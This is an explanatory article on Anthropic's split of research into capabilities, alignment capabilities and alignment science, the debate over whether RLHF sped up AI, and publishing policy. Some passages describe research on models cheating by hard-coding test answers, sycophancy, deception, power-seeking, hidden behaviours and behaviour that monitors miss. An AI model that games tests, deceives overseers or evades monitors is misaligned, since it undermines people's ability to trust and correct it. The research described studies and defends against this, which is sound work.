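# Anthropic's three categories of AI research: capabilities, alignment capabilities and alignment science

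## What are the three categories, and how is a project sorted into them?

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, sorts its research into three categories: capabilities, alignment capabilities and alignment science. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to behave as people intend, including when the system is more competent than the people who check it. The categories come from *Core views on AI safety*, a strategy statement published on 8 March 2023. In it, Anthropic argued that AI could have an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution, perhaps within a decade, and that nobody yet knew how to train very powerful systems to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless. It proposed to work on the problem mainly through experiments on its own large models, and divided that work into the three categories.

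### The definitions

Anthropic defines capabilities research as work that aims to make AI systems generally better at any sort of task, such as writing, generating images or playing games. This includes making large language models more efficient and improving reinforcement learning algorithms, which train a system by rewarding it for good results. Anthropic generally does not publish this research.

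Alignment capabilities research develops new training algorithms that make AI systems more helpful, honest, harmless, reliable and robust. Anthropic's examples are RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Constitutional AI, debate, debiasing and automated red-teaming. In debate, AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can spot errors. Debiasing reduces stereotyped outputs. In automated red-teaming, software generates inputs likely to provoke bad behaviour, and developers then train the model to respond better to them. Methods like these often have commercial value, but an algorithm still counts if it is too inefficient to use today or useful only for stronger systems.

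Researchers in alignment science study whether systems are really aligned, how well the training methods work, and how far those methods' success will carry over to more capable systems. Anthropic's examples are mechanistic interpretability, using language models to evaluate other language models, red-teaming, and influence functions, which are used to find the training examples that contributed to a given output.

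Red-teaming thus appears under both alignment headings. Researchers provoke a model and watch what happens in either case, but the work is alignment science if they want to learn about the model and alignment capabilities if they want to improve its behavior. Similarly, developing a better general reinforcement learning algorithm is capabilities research, while RLHF, which uses such an algorithm, is alignment capabilities research. Anthropic sorts projects by their purpose, not their side effects, so a training method stays in its category even if it also raises a model's general performance or the company's revenue. Anthropic relied on this when it defended RLHF as safety research.

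Sorting projects by aim makes the categories harder for outsiders to check, because an effect is easier to measure than a motive. The word "helpful" adds to the difficulty, because for most users a more helpful system is a better one. The only border case Anthropic acknowledged concerns honesty instead. It wrote that some of its honesty work falls between alignment science and alignment capabilities. For example, a study might measure whether a model can tell which of its own statements are true, and developers could then use the result to train the model to admit uncertainty.

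### How three of the methods work

RLHF starts with human comparisons. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues asked crowdworkers to hold open-ended conversations with a language model and showed them two possible responses at each step. Workers on the helpfulness task chose the better response. Workers on the harmlessness task tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful one. The researchers used these choices to train a second model, called a preference model, to score responses. They then trained the assistant by reinforcement learning, with that score as the reward, to move it towards responses that people would rate more highly.

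RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of human labels. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced the labels for harmlessness with roughly ten written principles. Their method has a supervised stage and a reinforcement learning stage. In the supervised stage, they gave harmful requests to a model trained only to be helpful. They had it criticise its own answer using one of the principles and rewrite the answer accordingly, then repeated the process with randomly chosen principles. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. The model first recommends an app, then notes in its critique that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal, and advises against it in the rewritten answer. The researchers then finetuned (further trained) a pretrained model on the final rewritten answers.

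In the reinforcement learning stage, the finetuned model produced pairs of answers to harmful requests, and a model picked the better of each pair according to a principle. The researchers trained a preference model on these AI judgements about harm, together with human judgements about helpfulness, and used its scores as the reward, as in RLHF.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability take a neural network that already works and try to reverse-engineer its computations into a form people can understand, without trying to change its behaviour. *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic's interpretability researchers, describes one way to do this. They train more interpretable components to approximate parts of the original network, then swap them in for those parts to build a replacement model. They then trace the steps of the computation on a chosen prompt and draw them as a graph.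 The graphs show only part of the model's steps, as Anthropic noted in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Anthropic's long-term hope, which it called "a big, risky bet", is to do something like a code review of a model that could find unsafe parts or give strong guarantees that it has none.

### Why capabilities research is on the list

Capabilities work produces the models that researchers in the other two categories study and use. Anthropic said it wanted large models because the most serious safety problems may arise only in systems near human level, and because methods such as debate and Constitutional AI work only on large models. It wanted its own models because interpretability research and training experiments require more access than another company's interface would provide.

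Anthropic's own experiments support part of this. In their RLHF study, Bai and colleagues found that alignment training lowered small models' scores on many standard tests. After the same training, models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) did better on tests that gave them no worked examples, and no worse on tests that did. A laboratory with only small models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how alignment training affects performance. Constitutional AI also depends on a model that can recognise harm, and Bai and colleagues found that this ability improved markedly as models became more capable.

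When Anthropic posted a summary of the 2023 document on LessWrong, an online forum used by AI safety researchers, one commenter disagreed with its reasoning. The commenter argued that a company that expects larger models to surprise it should stop scaling and first work out how capabilities emerged between existing generations, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4. Anthropic's reasons are good ones for having access to large models but weaker ones for making the next model stronger. Anthropic itself described a difficult trade-off between studying frontier systems and the risk of speeding up the deployment of dangerous ones.

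### Blue team, red team and the three scenarios

Anthropic compared alignment capabilities research to the blue team in a security exercise, which defends a system, and alignment science to the red team, which attacks it. The first group builds training methods, and the second tries to understand those methods and expose their limits. The comparison suits red-teaming and tests for deception, but it suits influence functions less well, because a researcher who traces an output back to its training data is explaining the model more than attacking it.

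Whether alignment capabilities or alignment science matters more depends on how hard alignment turns out to be, which Anthropic treated as unknown. In its optimistic scenarios, a catastrophe from safety failures is very unlikely, and RLHF and Constitutional AI are already largely sufficient. Alignment capabilities may then be the company's most valuable research, with alignment science confirming that the resulting systems are safe. In the intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can avert it. At the easier end of that range, Anthropic expected to make a lot of progress by refining methods like Constitutional AI. At the harder end, it expected to depend on alignment science to find the flaws in such methods, with interpretability as the most promising approach. In the pessimistic scenarios, nobody can control a system much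 more capable than humans. Alignment science would then have to provide the evidence for halting the development of advanced AI, including evidence that the training methods fail.

Another commenter on LessWrong objected that this "puts everything upside down". The commenter argued that alignment science is the foundation for alignment capabilities work, and that developers need it even when their training methods seem to work, because only a theory worked out in advance can show that a method is safe. The commenter defined alignment science more broadly than Anthropic did, as a field that would include ethics, game theory and control theory.

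In the 2023 document, Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, and that developers should assume they may be in a pessimistic scenario until they have sufficient evidence otherwise. A model that passes very hard tests could be well aligned, or it could only be acting as if it were. Apparent success therefore doesn't justify dropping alignment science. The ranking by scenario describes where the most valuable contribution would come from, given the true difficulty of the problem, not the order in which to do the work. In the LessWrong thread, an Anthropic employee answering a different question gave a reason to build training methods early anyway: in many pessimistic scenarios, easy techniques appear to work and then fail, and nobody can study that failure by experiment without having the techniques. The commenter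 and Anthropic still disagreed about evidence. The commenter wanted a theoretical explanation before deployment, while Anthropic doubted that anyone could find the important failures "from the armchair alone".

### Sorting three recent projects

A research team's name doesn't reliably show which category its work belongs to. The blog index of Anthropic's Alignment Science team lists RLHF, Constitutional AI and newer training methods alongside evaluations and audits, so the team works in both alignment categories. Projects have to be sorted by the categories' definitions instead, and three projects from 2025 and 2026 are a fair test of those definitions. The sorting is this reference's own, not Anthropic's.

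Inoculation prompting is a way to train a model on flawed data without teaching it the flaw. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested this on coding exercises whose sample solutions cheated by hard-coding the answer to a visible test. The researchers added an instruction to each training prompt asking for that kind of cheating, then removed the instruction when they tested the model. The resulting model cheated less than one trained on the same solutions without the instruction. Wichers and colleagues suggest that once the prompt already produces the bad behaviour, training doesn't push the model to adopt it as a general habit. The technique also reduced sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), toxic replies and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, though changing one word of the instruction made it much less effective in the sycophancy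 experiment.

This is clearly alignment capabilities research by its main aim, but parts of it also fit the other two categories. Even when every sample solution cheated, two of the four instructions left the model writing correct code more often than before any finetuning, probably because it still learned syntax and how to follow instructions. Someone sorting by effects would see a small gain in capabilities. The paper also contains some alignment science. Wichers and colleagues measured whether instructions that provoke more bad behaviour beforehand give better protection, and found correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. They also found that two of six models became more willing to misbehave on request. *Countdown-Code* (2026), by another group, later tested the same technique and found that two models cheated almost all the time with the instruction present and almost never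 once it was removed. That test belongs under alignment science, despite using the same technique, because its purpose was to learn how the technique behaves.

Petri, an open-source tool for auditing models that Anthropic released in October 2025, is easy to classify. It does not train anything, so it falls under alignment science. A researcher describes a situation to explore, an auditor agent plays it out with the target model by simulating users and software tools, and a judge model scores the transcripts for behaviours such as deception and power-seeking. The pilot covered 14 models and 111 situations. Anthropic hopes the scores will help direct "applied alignment" work, but researchers who develop alignment methods usually use the findings of those who test models, and this does not change Petri's purpose. Anthropic has since used Petri to assess every Claude model from Sonnet 4.5 onwards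 and has handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people outside the company will see the results as neutral.

The automated alignment agent A3 (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) is harder to categorise. It starts from a single example of bad behaviour, proposes hypotheses about which kinds of request trigger it, and generates harmful requests and harmless counterparts to test them. It then finetunes the model on a mixture of the data and checks the repair on kinds of request that it held back from training. On an outside benchmark, the sycophancy rate of a small open model, Qwen-2.5-7B Instruct, fell from 68% to 42%, while its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning barely changed. Results were weaker on a Llama model, where the agent had to make ordinary data 85% of the training mixture to stop the model from losing other skills.

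A3 is alignment capabilities research because its purpose is to repair models. But about half of what it does, mapping the extent of a failure and testing whether a repair generalises, would count as alignment science if a person did it as a separate study. The 2023 definitions have no rule for classifying a system that does both in one loop. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is hard to classify for a similar reason. It describes AI agents that devised training methods and data to counter ten kinds of alignment failure. The agents' output is alignment capabilities work, but the researchers were asking whether such agents can do alignment research at all.

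A3 is easier to distinguish from capabilities research than RLHF is. Zhang and colleagues aimed to keep any loss on capability benchmarks within 1%, so they were trying to preserve the model's general ability while changing its behaviour. Developers use RLHF to train directly for helpfulness, which depends largely on how good the assistant is at the task.

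## Was RLHF safety research, and how much did it speed up AI?

RLHF made chatbots safer and more valuable, and safety researchers disagreed about whether developing it counted as safety work. It did under Anthropic's rule, which sorts projects by their aim, but that rule doesn't settle whether the work did more good than harm. Critics worried that RLHF also made AI more capable in general, a side effect of safety research called a capabilities externality, because faster progress leaves less time to learn how to control dangerous systems.

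### Anthropic's and Christiano's defences

Anthropic gave three reasons for counting RLHF as safety research. One was that later work depended on it, including Constitutional AI, AI-generated evaluations, automated red-teaming and debate. This is clearly true of Constitutional AI, which adapts RLHF. Another was that alignment training makes models more honest and corrigible (willing to accept correction), so they can help with alignment research. AI agents, including those that Chen and colleagues tested, have since done some of that research, though they also needed strong general capabilities.

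Anthropic's last reason was that developers may invest more in safety if they see that alignment work makes models more valuable. This is the weakest of the three reasons, because more valuable models also give developers the money and motive to build stronger ones, which is what the critics feared.

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, had published a more detailed defence, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, in January 2023. Christiano expected simple versions of RLHF to run into trouble, because people find it hard to judge the consequences of an AI system's actions and because a system could behave well until it was able to cause harm too quickly for anyone to correct. He wanted to work on fixes, but most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 weren't interested in these deeper problems because they thought training with expensive human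 judgements was impractical. He thought a working version of RLHF would show that such training was practical, let researchers study real failures instead of predicting them, and provide the technical ingredients for more ambitious methods such as debate.

Christiano also warned that progress on RLHF is not automatically progress on alignment. He thought researchers should have to argue that their work addresses an important failure. This test is stricter than Anthropic's, since a project that makes a chatbot more polite to customers could count as alignment capabilities research because of its aim and still fail Christiano's test. He was most interested in training models to answer correctly when people can't easily judge the answer, making very rare failures even rarer, and building small examples of the kind of deceptive behaviour that might one day be catastrophic.

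Some critics said that RLHF hides problems by removing their symptoms. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without it, and that developers who lacked RLHF would have tried cruder fixes rather than deeper ones. He took more seriously the objection that most of the benefits he claimed aren't real if training on human evaluations can't work at all for powerful systems. But he thought nobody had shown that it can't work. He thought the existing arguments made it plausible that models would learn to deceive their overseers, but couldn't justify 90% confidence rather than 50%.

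### Did alignment training make models more capable?

The alignment tax is the capability or usefulness that a model loses through alignment training. Two experiments from 2022 suggested that this training could instead make a model more capable or useful. At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues found that human labellers preferred the outputs of InstructGPT, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained with RLHF, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and no such training. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues found that RLHF made small models less capable but large ones more capable.

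OpenAI's labellers judged how well a model did what the user wanted, and a small model can do that better than a large one without knowing more. The Anthropic tests are better evidence about capability, but RLHF improved the large models' results only when they had no worked examples to follow. This suggests that RLHF mostly made existing ability easier to use.

Since those two experiments, developers have replaced much of the human feedback with feedback from AI models. They also use reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming tasks, where software can check the answer. That training is meant to improve capabilities directly, so the 2022 results are a poor guide to what reinforcement learning adds to a model today.

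### How much did ChatGPT speed up AI?

In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF. Two months later, Christiano wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He thought imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy good examples, worked nearly as well. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, and that RLHF explained most of ChatGPT's success.

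Christiano at first found the $10 billion figure unreasonable. Habryka defended it by estimating total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion. He thought the total could vary by about half depending on the year, and that the success or failure of products explained about half of that variation, or $50–125 billion. To have added $10 billion, ChatGPT would have to account for 8–20% of this, which he found plausible because it was by far the biggest AI product in years. Christiano hadn't realised that Habryka was defining investment so broadly, and once he understood this, he was willing to accept an increase of 2–5%. Another commenter thought the total was inflated and guessed about $50 billion for the major companies, which would make $10 billion a much larger proportional increase.

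They still disagreed about how much ChatGPT's release had sped up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks). Christiano guessed that AGI would have arrived 1–4 weeks later without it, while Habryka guessed 8–16 weeks. Habryka expected much of the new money to go directly towards AGI, and so to shorten timelines three to five times as much per dollar as other AI investment. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies.

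Both ranges are for ChatGPT as a whole, so RLHF's share has to be smaller. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would make RLHF's share at least 4–8 weeks. Christiano thought a ChatGPT trained only on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect, which would make RLHF's share close to zero. The dispute therefore depends more on whether supervised training would have had a similar effect than on the investment figures.

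The evidence on that choice was thin. Christiano had seen head-to-head comparisons of two models that OpenAI had offered to developers: text-davinci-002, trained by supervised learning, and text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF. The comparisons suggested that the RLHF model was only modestly better. He credited ChatGPT's success to its design as a conversational assistant, easy public access, and people not having noticed how good language models had become. Other commenters pointed out that OpenAI might have changed more than the training method between the two models. One of them, who had tried text-davinci-002 in small Turing tests, found ChatGPT far better at dialogue.

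Habryka's main evidence came a little later, from Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft put into its Bing search engine. Sydney behaved so badly with some users that Habryka called it "economically unviable". Another LessWrong user, Gwern, had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF, and Habryka concluded that RLHF had made the difference between a viable product and an unviable one. But Sydney also repeated itself often, which text-davinci-002 did not, so Microsoft may have trained it poorly. Sydney could also search the web, and users planted text for it to find. One commenter suggested that RLHF adds little to a model's good answers and does more to prevent bad ones. If so, comparisons of average quality would understate its commercial value, because companies decide whether to release a model largely by its worst behaviour.

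Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about whether someone else would soon have built the same thing. Christiano was sure that developers would have adopted RLHF sooner or later. He believed that John Schulman, whose team he credited with building ChatGPT, would have made it or something equally good without the earlier safety work. Habryka answered that Anthropic, which employed many of the same people, was the only other capabilities-focused laboratory to have set up its own RLHF pipeline. He also thought that Schulman, who cared about safety, might have stopped if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF was removing an obstacle to commercial use.

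If others would soon have built RLHF anyway, the early work did less harm but also less good, because its benefit was only a head start. Christiano acknowledged a version of this problem, saying that most of the methods meant to follow RLHF didn't work well on GPT-3, so researchers could have waited and used the time for approaches that suited smaller models. Methods like debate needed models about 100 times larger than he had expected before they became interesting.

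In a footnote added long after the post, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He thought the case against safety-motivated people helping to train language models at all was stronger than the case against RLHF. Richard Ngo's 2026 history, *What just happened?*, argues that alignment researchers did so much to advance AI that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning.

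### What do the side effects of safety research cost?

Christiano had also argued more generally that safety researchers' side effects should be a small part of total AI progress, because few people work on safety and they aren't trying to speed AI up. Conjecture, an AI safety company, responded to this and his other arguments in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). It argued that if every alignment researcher reasoned this way, their small accelerations would quickly add up. It wanted an overwhelming case before anyone advanced capabilities for the sake of alignment, because money and prestige already reward people for finding reasons to do so.

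In the LessWrong discussion of *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, one commenter asked for numbers and offered an estimate with three factors:

| Factor | What it measures | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| A | Researchers working on existential safety, as a share of all AI researchers | 1% or 10%, depending on the definition |
| B | How much safety researchers speed up capabilities by accident, compared with working on capabilities directly | 10% |
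| C | The harm of speeding up capabilities by a month, compared with the benefit of speeding up safety research by a month | 10 |

Suppose A is 10%. A month of work by all safety researchers then speeds up capabilities by 10% of 10% of a month, or 1% of a month. Each month of faster capabilities does ten times as much harm as a month of safety research does good, so the side effects cancel 10% of the benefit. If A is 1%, they cancel 1%. The commenter thought the true figure was nearer 1%, because capabilities research is only one of the things that bring powerful AI closer. Others include better hardware and experience with products, and capabilities research probably accounts for less than 30% of the total. Avoiding every topic with side effects would lose more of the benefit. If that ruled out 30% of safety topics, the commenter expected the loss to be at least two to four times worse than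 cutting all safety work by 30%, because crowding researchers into fewer topics brings diminishing returns.

The estimate depends most on B, which the commenter said many people in the safety community would put at 100%, or even ten times higher for good alignment work. With the other guesses unchanged, a B of 100% would make the side effects cancel 10–100% of the benefit, and a B ten times higher would make them one to ten times as large as the benefit. All three factors are guesses, and B is an average over many projects. B could be low even if a few projects speed up AI a great deal, and Habryka thought RLHF was one of these. The estimate is therefore better as an argument against trying to avoid all side effects than as a defence of any particular project.

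Most alignment researchers seem to think a project shouldn't be ruled out just because it might advance capabilities. AE Studio, a technology company that does alignment research, surveyed more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, and about 70% disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that might advance capabilities. But the respondents were judging a principle that affects their own work, so the survey is weak evidence about how much such work advances capabilities.

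### Does a small acceleration grow over time?

Conjecture argued that averages like these don't account for compounding. If progress is exponential, a small early speedup leads to a much larger difference later. In Conjecture's graph, a slight early increase made the first lethal AGI arrive considerably sooner.

The graph does not support this. Suppose capability C grows in proportion to its current level, so that dC/dt = kC. A discovery that raises C by a fraction g then brings every later milestone forward by ln(1 + g)/k, regardless of when the discovery happens. If capability doubles every year, a discovery that raises it by 1% saves about five days. One critic in the comments pointed out that an advance shortens timelines only by the time the rest of the field would have needed to make the same progress. Another calculated that the "small" increase in the graph was a doubling.

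Conjecture answered that the graph was only an illustration, and that an extra $2 billion of investment growing at 20% a year becomes much more than $2 billion after ten years. The extra money does grow, but so does the rest of the field's investment, so the lead measured in time stays the same. For Conjecture to be right, a discovery would have to change how fast the field moves from a given level of capability, for example by attracting new companies and investors. ChatGPT may well have done this, but that is a separate claim and needs evidence about investment of the kind discussed in the exchange between Habryka and Christiano.

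Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had a different reason to think that speeding up AI even slightly is harmful. In his toy model, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that people work on in parallel. The other 100 are serial work, made up of four pieces that each take 25 years however many people work on them. If AGI is 26 years away, research that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it completes all the parallel work, because it leaves too little time for the serial pieces. Soares thought that capabilities research justified by its alignment benefits usually advances the parallel work but takes away serial time, which alignment needs more.

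This would make C in the three-factor estimate much larger than 10, but only for certain AGI arrival dates. In the toy model, losing two years makes no difference if AGI is 40 years away, because there is still time for the serial work, or if it is 15 years away, because there was never enough time. Soares did not expect AGI to take decades. The commenter who made the three-factor estimate objected that Soares had presented no evidence that alignment is serial and capabilities research is not. Soares gave examples from the history of science, such as Einstein's years of work on general relativity, but these show only that some problems need long individual effort and don't establish that alignment is one of them.

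### Would avoiding RLHF have created an overhang?

Christiano argued that avoiding RLHF would have created an overhang, meaning capability that existing models or hardware could already yield but nobody has yet drawn out. He thought people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been slower at first but faster and more abrupt once they noticed. He preferred earlier warning because he expected most effective safety work to happen when researchers can directly study systems that are close to being dangerous.

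Conjecture replied that using up an overhang is the same as discovering new capabilities. It gave the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. A small group of people around the game AI Dungeon knew the technique for a few years before it spread, and Conjecture believed that this delay had slowed progress drastically. A commenter on the LessWrong copy thought the delay had made almost no difference, because the technique became popular around the time models became good enough to use it.

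In another reply, a commenter put numbers on the overhang argument. Making AI look a year more advanced now might bring dangerous AI only half a year closer, because hardware, training and investment also take time. Slower progress later would give back half of the lost year. If a year close to the arrival of dangerous AI is worth twice as much for safety as a year now, the half-year regained later makes up for the year lost now. This holds only if the time does come back later and people use it well. A critic pointed out that if an overhang were the only thing standing between the world and AGI, using it up faster would obviously be bad. Even the commenter who proposed the numbers thought that acceleration had probably stopped being beneficial around GPT-3, and that by 2023 faster progress was probably harmful overall, though less harmful than if none of the time came back.

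## Do the categories decide what Anthropic publishes and releases?

The categories guide what Anthropic publishes but don't fully determine it. In the 2023 document, Anthropic gave a publishing rule only for capabilities research, which it "generally" doesn't publish because it does not want to speed up AI progress. It also aims to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities", even when it publishes nothing about how it achieved them. It did not promise to publish all its alignment research.

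Anthropic gave Claude as an example of this caution. It trained the first version in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. By March 2023 it had begun to deploy Claude because, it said, the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed.

The rule has a weakness because Anthropic sorts research by its aim, and the aim doesn't determine whether publishing the research speeds up AI.

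### Was holding Claude back a decision about alignment research?

In the LessWrong discussion of Anthropic's document, one commenter argued that by holding Claude back, the company had in effect already withheld alignment capabilities research for fear of its side effects. Much of what made Claude both safe and useful came from RLHF and its variant with AI feedback. The commenter approved of this caution and suggested that Anthropic be equally careful about publishing other research of this kind.

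The dates count against part of this argument. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists the RLHF paper under April 2022 and Constitutional AI under December 2022, so the company had described both methods publicly before it announced that it was deploying Claude. It held back the model. A finished model combines general capability with alignment training and doesn't belong to any one category, so Anthropic can't use a rule about publishing research to decide when to release it.

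Commenters also disagreed about whether the delay had slowed anyone down. One said that news of Claude's abilities had reached OpenAI employees, and put roughly 30% probability on OpenAI having built ChatGPT largely because someone had seen or heard about a demonstration. Another replied that OpenAI alone was responsible for releasing ChatGPT, and that a model competitors hear about still speeds up AI less than one its developer promotes and sells. Someone also commented that knowing a result is possible is often most of what a competitor needs. If so, Anthropic was right to worry about demonstrations as well as papers.

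### What Hyena and H3 took from interpretability

The commenter's other example was Hyena, a design for language models that researchers at Stanford and the Mila institute in Montreal had just published. The commenter quoted its creators as saying that the work wouldn't have been possible without progress in mechanistic interpretability. That would mean alignment science can help capabilities research too.

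The debt is clearest in Hyena's predecessor, H3. Most large language models are transformers, which rely on attention. Attention compares every token (a word or part of a word) with the others, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. State space models instead keep a running summary of the text, and their computation grows almost in proportion to length, but they were worse at predicting language. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) tried to find out why.

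Fu and colleagues started from Anthropic's research on induction heads, parts of a transformer that look for an earlier appearance of the current token and predict that whatever followed it then will follow it again. If a text has already mentioned "Dr Okafor", an induction head makes "Okafor" more likely the next time "Dr" appears. Anthropic's researchers had argued that this mechanism explains most of a transformer's ability to learn from its context. Fu and colleagues tested models on a simple version of the task. When a special symbol appears for the second time, the model has to output what followed it the first time. In a related test, associative recall, the model is given several pairs and has to supply the partner of one item.

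The table shows the accuracy of small two-layer models on both tests and the perplexity of larger models on ordinary web text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Design | Induction test | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (older state space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces (older state space model) | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
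| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | not given | not given | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | not given | not given | 19.6 |

Fu and colleagues concluded from the failures that the older models could not remember what came after a particular event or compare tokens in different places. They designed H3 to do both. One state space model keeps track of the last few tokens, so the layer can check whether the previous token matches the target. If it does, a multiplication passes the current token to a second state space model, which stores it. Another multiplication releases the stored token when the target appears again.

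Much of the diagnosis therefore came from interpretability, and it led to a better design. H3 came within 0.4 points of the transformer, while the better of the two older designs was 3.4 points behind. But most of the parts came from elsewhere. The multiplication steps came from linear attention, a variant of attention that needs less computation, and the associative recall test came from a 2016 paper that predates Anthropic. H3 also beat the transformer only as a hybrid, when Fu and colleagues kept two ordinary attention layers in the model. Gated State Spaces did almost as well with the same two layers. The insight from induction heads explains most of the improvement in the pure state space model, but very little of the hybrid's advantage over the transformer.

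In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) generalised H3 and relied more on interpretability. They made the recall tests harder, with longer sequences and larger vocabularies, and used them to choose between versions of their design. They also found that the tests ranked models in the same order as performance on real text did. This may have been the more valuable thing to borrow, since a test that takes little compute and predicts how well a design will handle language can save a developer expensive training runs.

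Hyena's own gains were modest. With 355 million parameters, it roughly matched a transformer while using about 20% less training computation, but a smaller version saved almost nothing. Hyena ran 100 times faster than a highly optimised form of attention on texts of 64,000 tokens, but slower on short ones. Poli and colleagues tested language models only below a billion parameters, a tiny fraction of GPT-3's size. The commenter was right that alignment science had helped capabilities researchers, but these results don't show that it had sped up the most advanced models.

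### How risky is it to publish interpretability research?

Interpretability researchers argued about this on LessWrong in 2023. One of them, in a post on H3, doubted that either design would shorten timelines much, but took the general risk more seriously because of them. A commenter replied that no advance credited to interpretability had yet contributed to a state-of-the-art model, but warned against taking much comfort from this, because such advances are rare and a single one could matter a lot.

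In an earlier post, two researchers in the field gave a reason to expect the risk to grow. Understanding a network better helps people control it and also helps people improve it, so interpretability will probably become useful for both purposes at about the same time. It may have caused no harm so far simply because it didn't work well enough yet. The researchers recommended showing the most fundamental findings to a few trusted people first, and widely publishing low-risk work, such as a description of one more circuit in a known model.

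Other researchers thought secrecy would do more harm than good, because the field was small and needed newcomers. One researcher argued that choosing what to study matters more than choosing what to publish, since work that would be harmful to publish is usually not worth doing. Another commenter favoured research on models' values over general theories of how networks compute, because research on values would be less useful to capabilities researchers.

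On either view, "alignment science" is too broad a category to base a publishing decision on. It includes both a description of one more circuit and a general theory of how networks store information, and the theory could help someone design a better network.

### Olah's answer

Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder known for his interpretability research, replied to the commenter who had raised RLHF and Hyena. Olah thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what Anthropic regards as safe to publish, but said the company doesn't consider any research area "blanket safe to publish". It weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and has a formal review for difficult cases.

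Under this procedure, a project's category gives only a first estimate of whether Anthropic will publish it. Capabilities research will usually fail the test because it has little safety benefit to outweigh the risk, and most alignment research will pass. But Anthropic could withhold a training method that makes models much more useful, or publish a capabilities result that warns of a danger. Outsiders can't tell how often it does either, because they see only what it releases.

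### What Anthropic publishes now

Anthropic publishes a lot of research on both alignment capabilities and alignment science. Its Alignment Science Blog lists 19 articles for January to July 2026. Some describe training methods, such as teaching a model the content of its written specification before the main alignment training. Others describe tests, such as AuditBench, a set of 56 language models with hidden behaviours for auditors to find. The company also gives away tools, including Petri and Bloom. Bloom generates tests for any behaviour a researcher specifies.

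Some of this work could plausibly improve capabilities. In June 2025, the team published an algorithm for drawing skills out of pretrained models without human supervision, which might help any developer get better performance from a model. Other articles carry a risk that the 2023 rule didn't mention. SLEIGHT-Bench, from May 2026, collects examples of behaviour that AI monitors fail to catch. Developers need these examples to fix their monitors, but someone could also use them to evade a monitor.

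As of November 2026, Anthropic's research page lists seven teams: Alignment, Economics, Engineering, Frontier Red Team, Interpretability, Science and Societal Impacts. It divides the Alignment team's work in a way similar to the 2023 categories, though it doesn't use them. "Alignment training", which develops methods and data for making Claude helpful, harmless and honest, closely matches alignment capabilities. "Evaluation and oversight" covers most of alignment science, but also includes building safety structures around the models. Interpretability, which the 2023 document placed under alignment science, has its own team.

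None of the seven is a capabilities team, which is consistent with the 2023 rule. This is weak evidence, though, because general improvements could also appear in engineering posts or separate papers. The Frontier Red Team fits the rule less well. Its job is to find the full extent of what current models can do, and the page lists 38 of its posts. Such posts can warn people about dangerous abilities, but they can also be the kind of demonstration that Anthropic wanted to be careful about.

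The 2023 document, including the publishing rule, was still on Anthropic's website in July 2026. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals from 2026, doesn't repeat the rule and groups its goals under security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Anthropic removed parts of the roadmap's public version, partly to protect intellectual property and to avoid helping attackers. A company that sells leading models has similar reasons to keep its capabilities research secret, so Anthropic's silence about that research doesn't show whether it still worries about speeding up the field.

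### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

Anthropic's release practice has changed more visibly than its publishing practice. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as better than the best existing models. Critics say its new models now routinely advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and that Anthropic had promised not to do this.

The 2023 document contains no such promise. Anthropic wrote that it must make "every effort" to keep safety research from speeding up dangerous deployments, but it didn't rule out releasing the most capable model available. The passage about Claude describes one past decision, and it doesn't show that Claude was behind its competitors when Anthropic began deploying it. A commenter on Anthropic's LessWrong post noticed that a "smaller" gap could mean Claude was still ahead.

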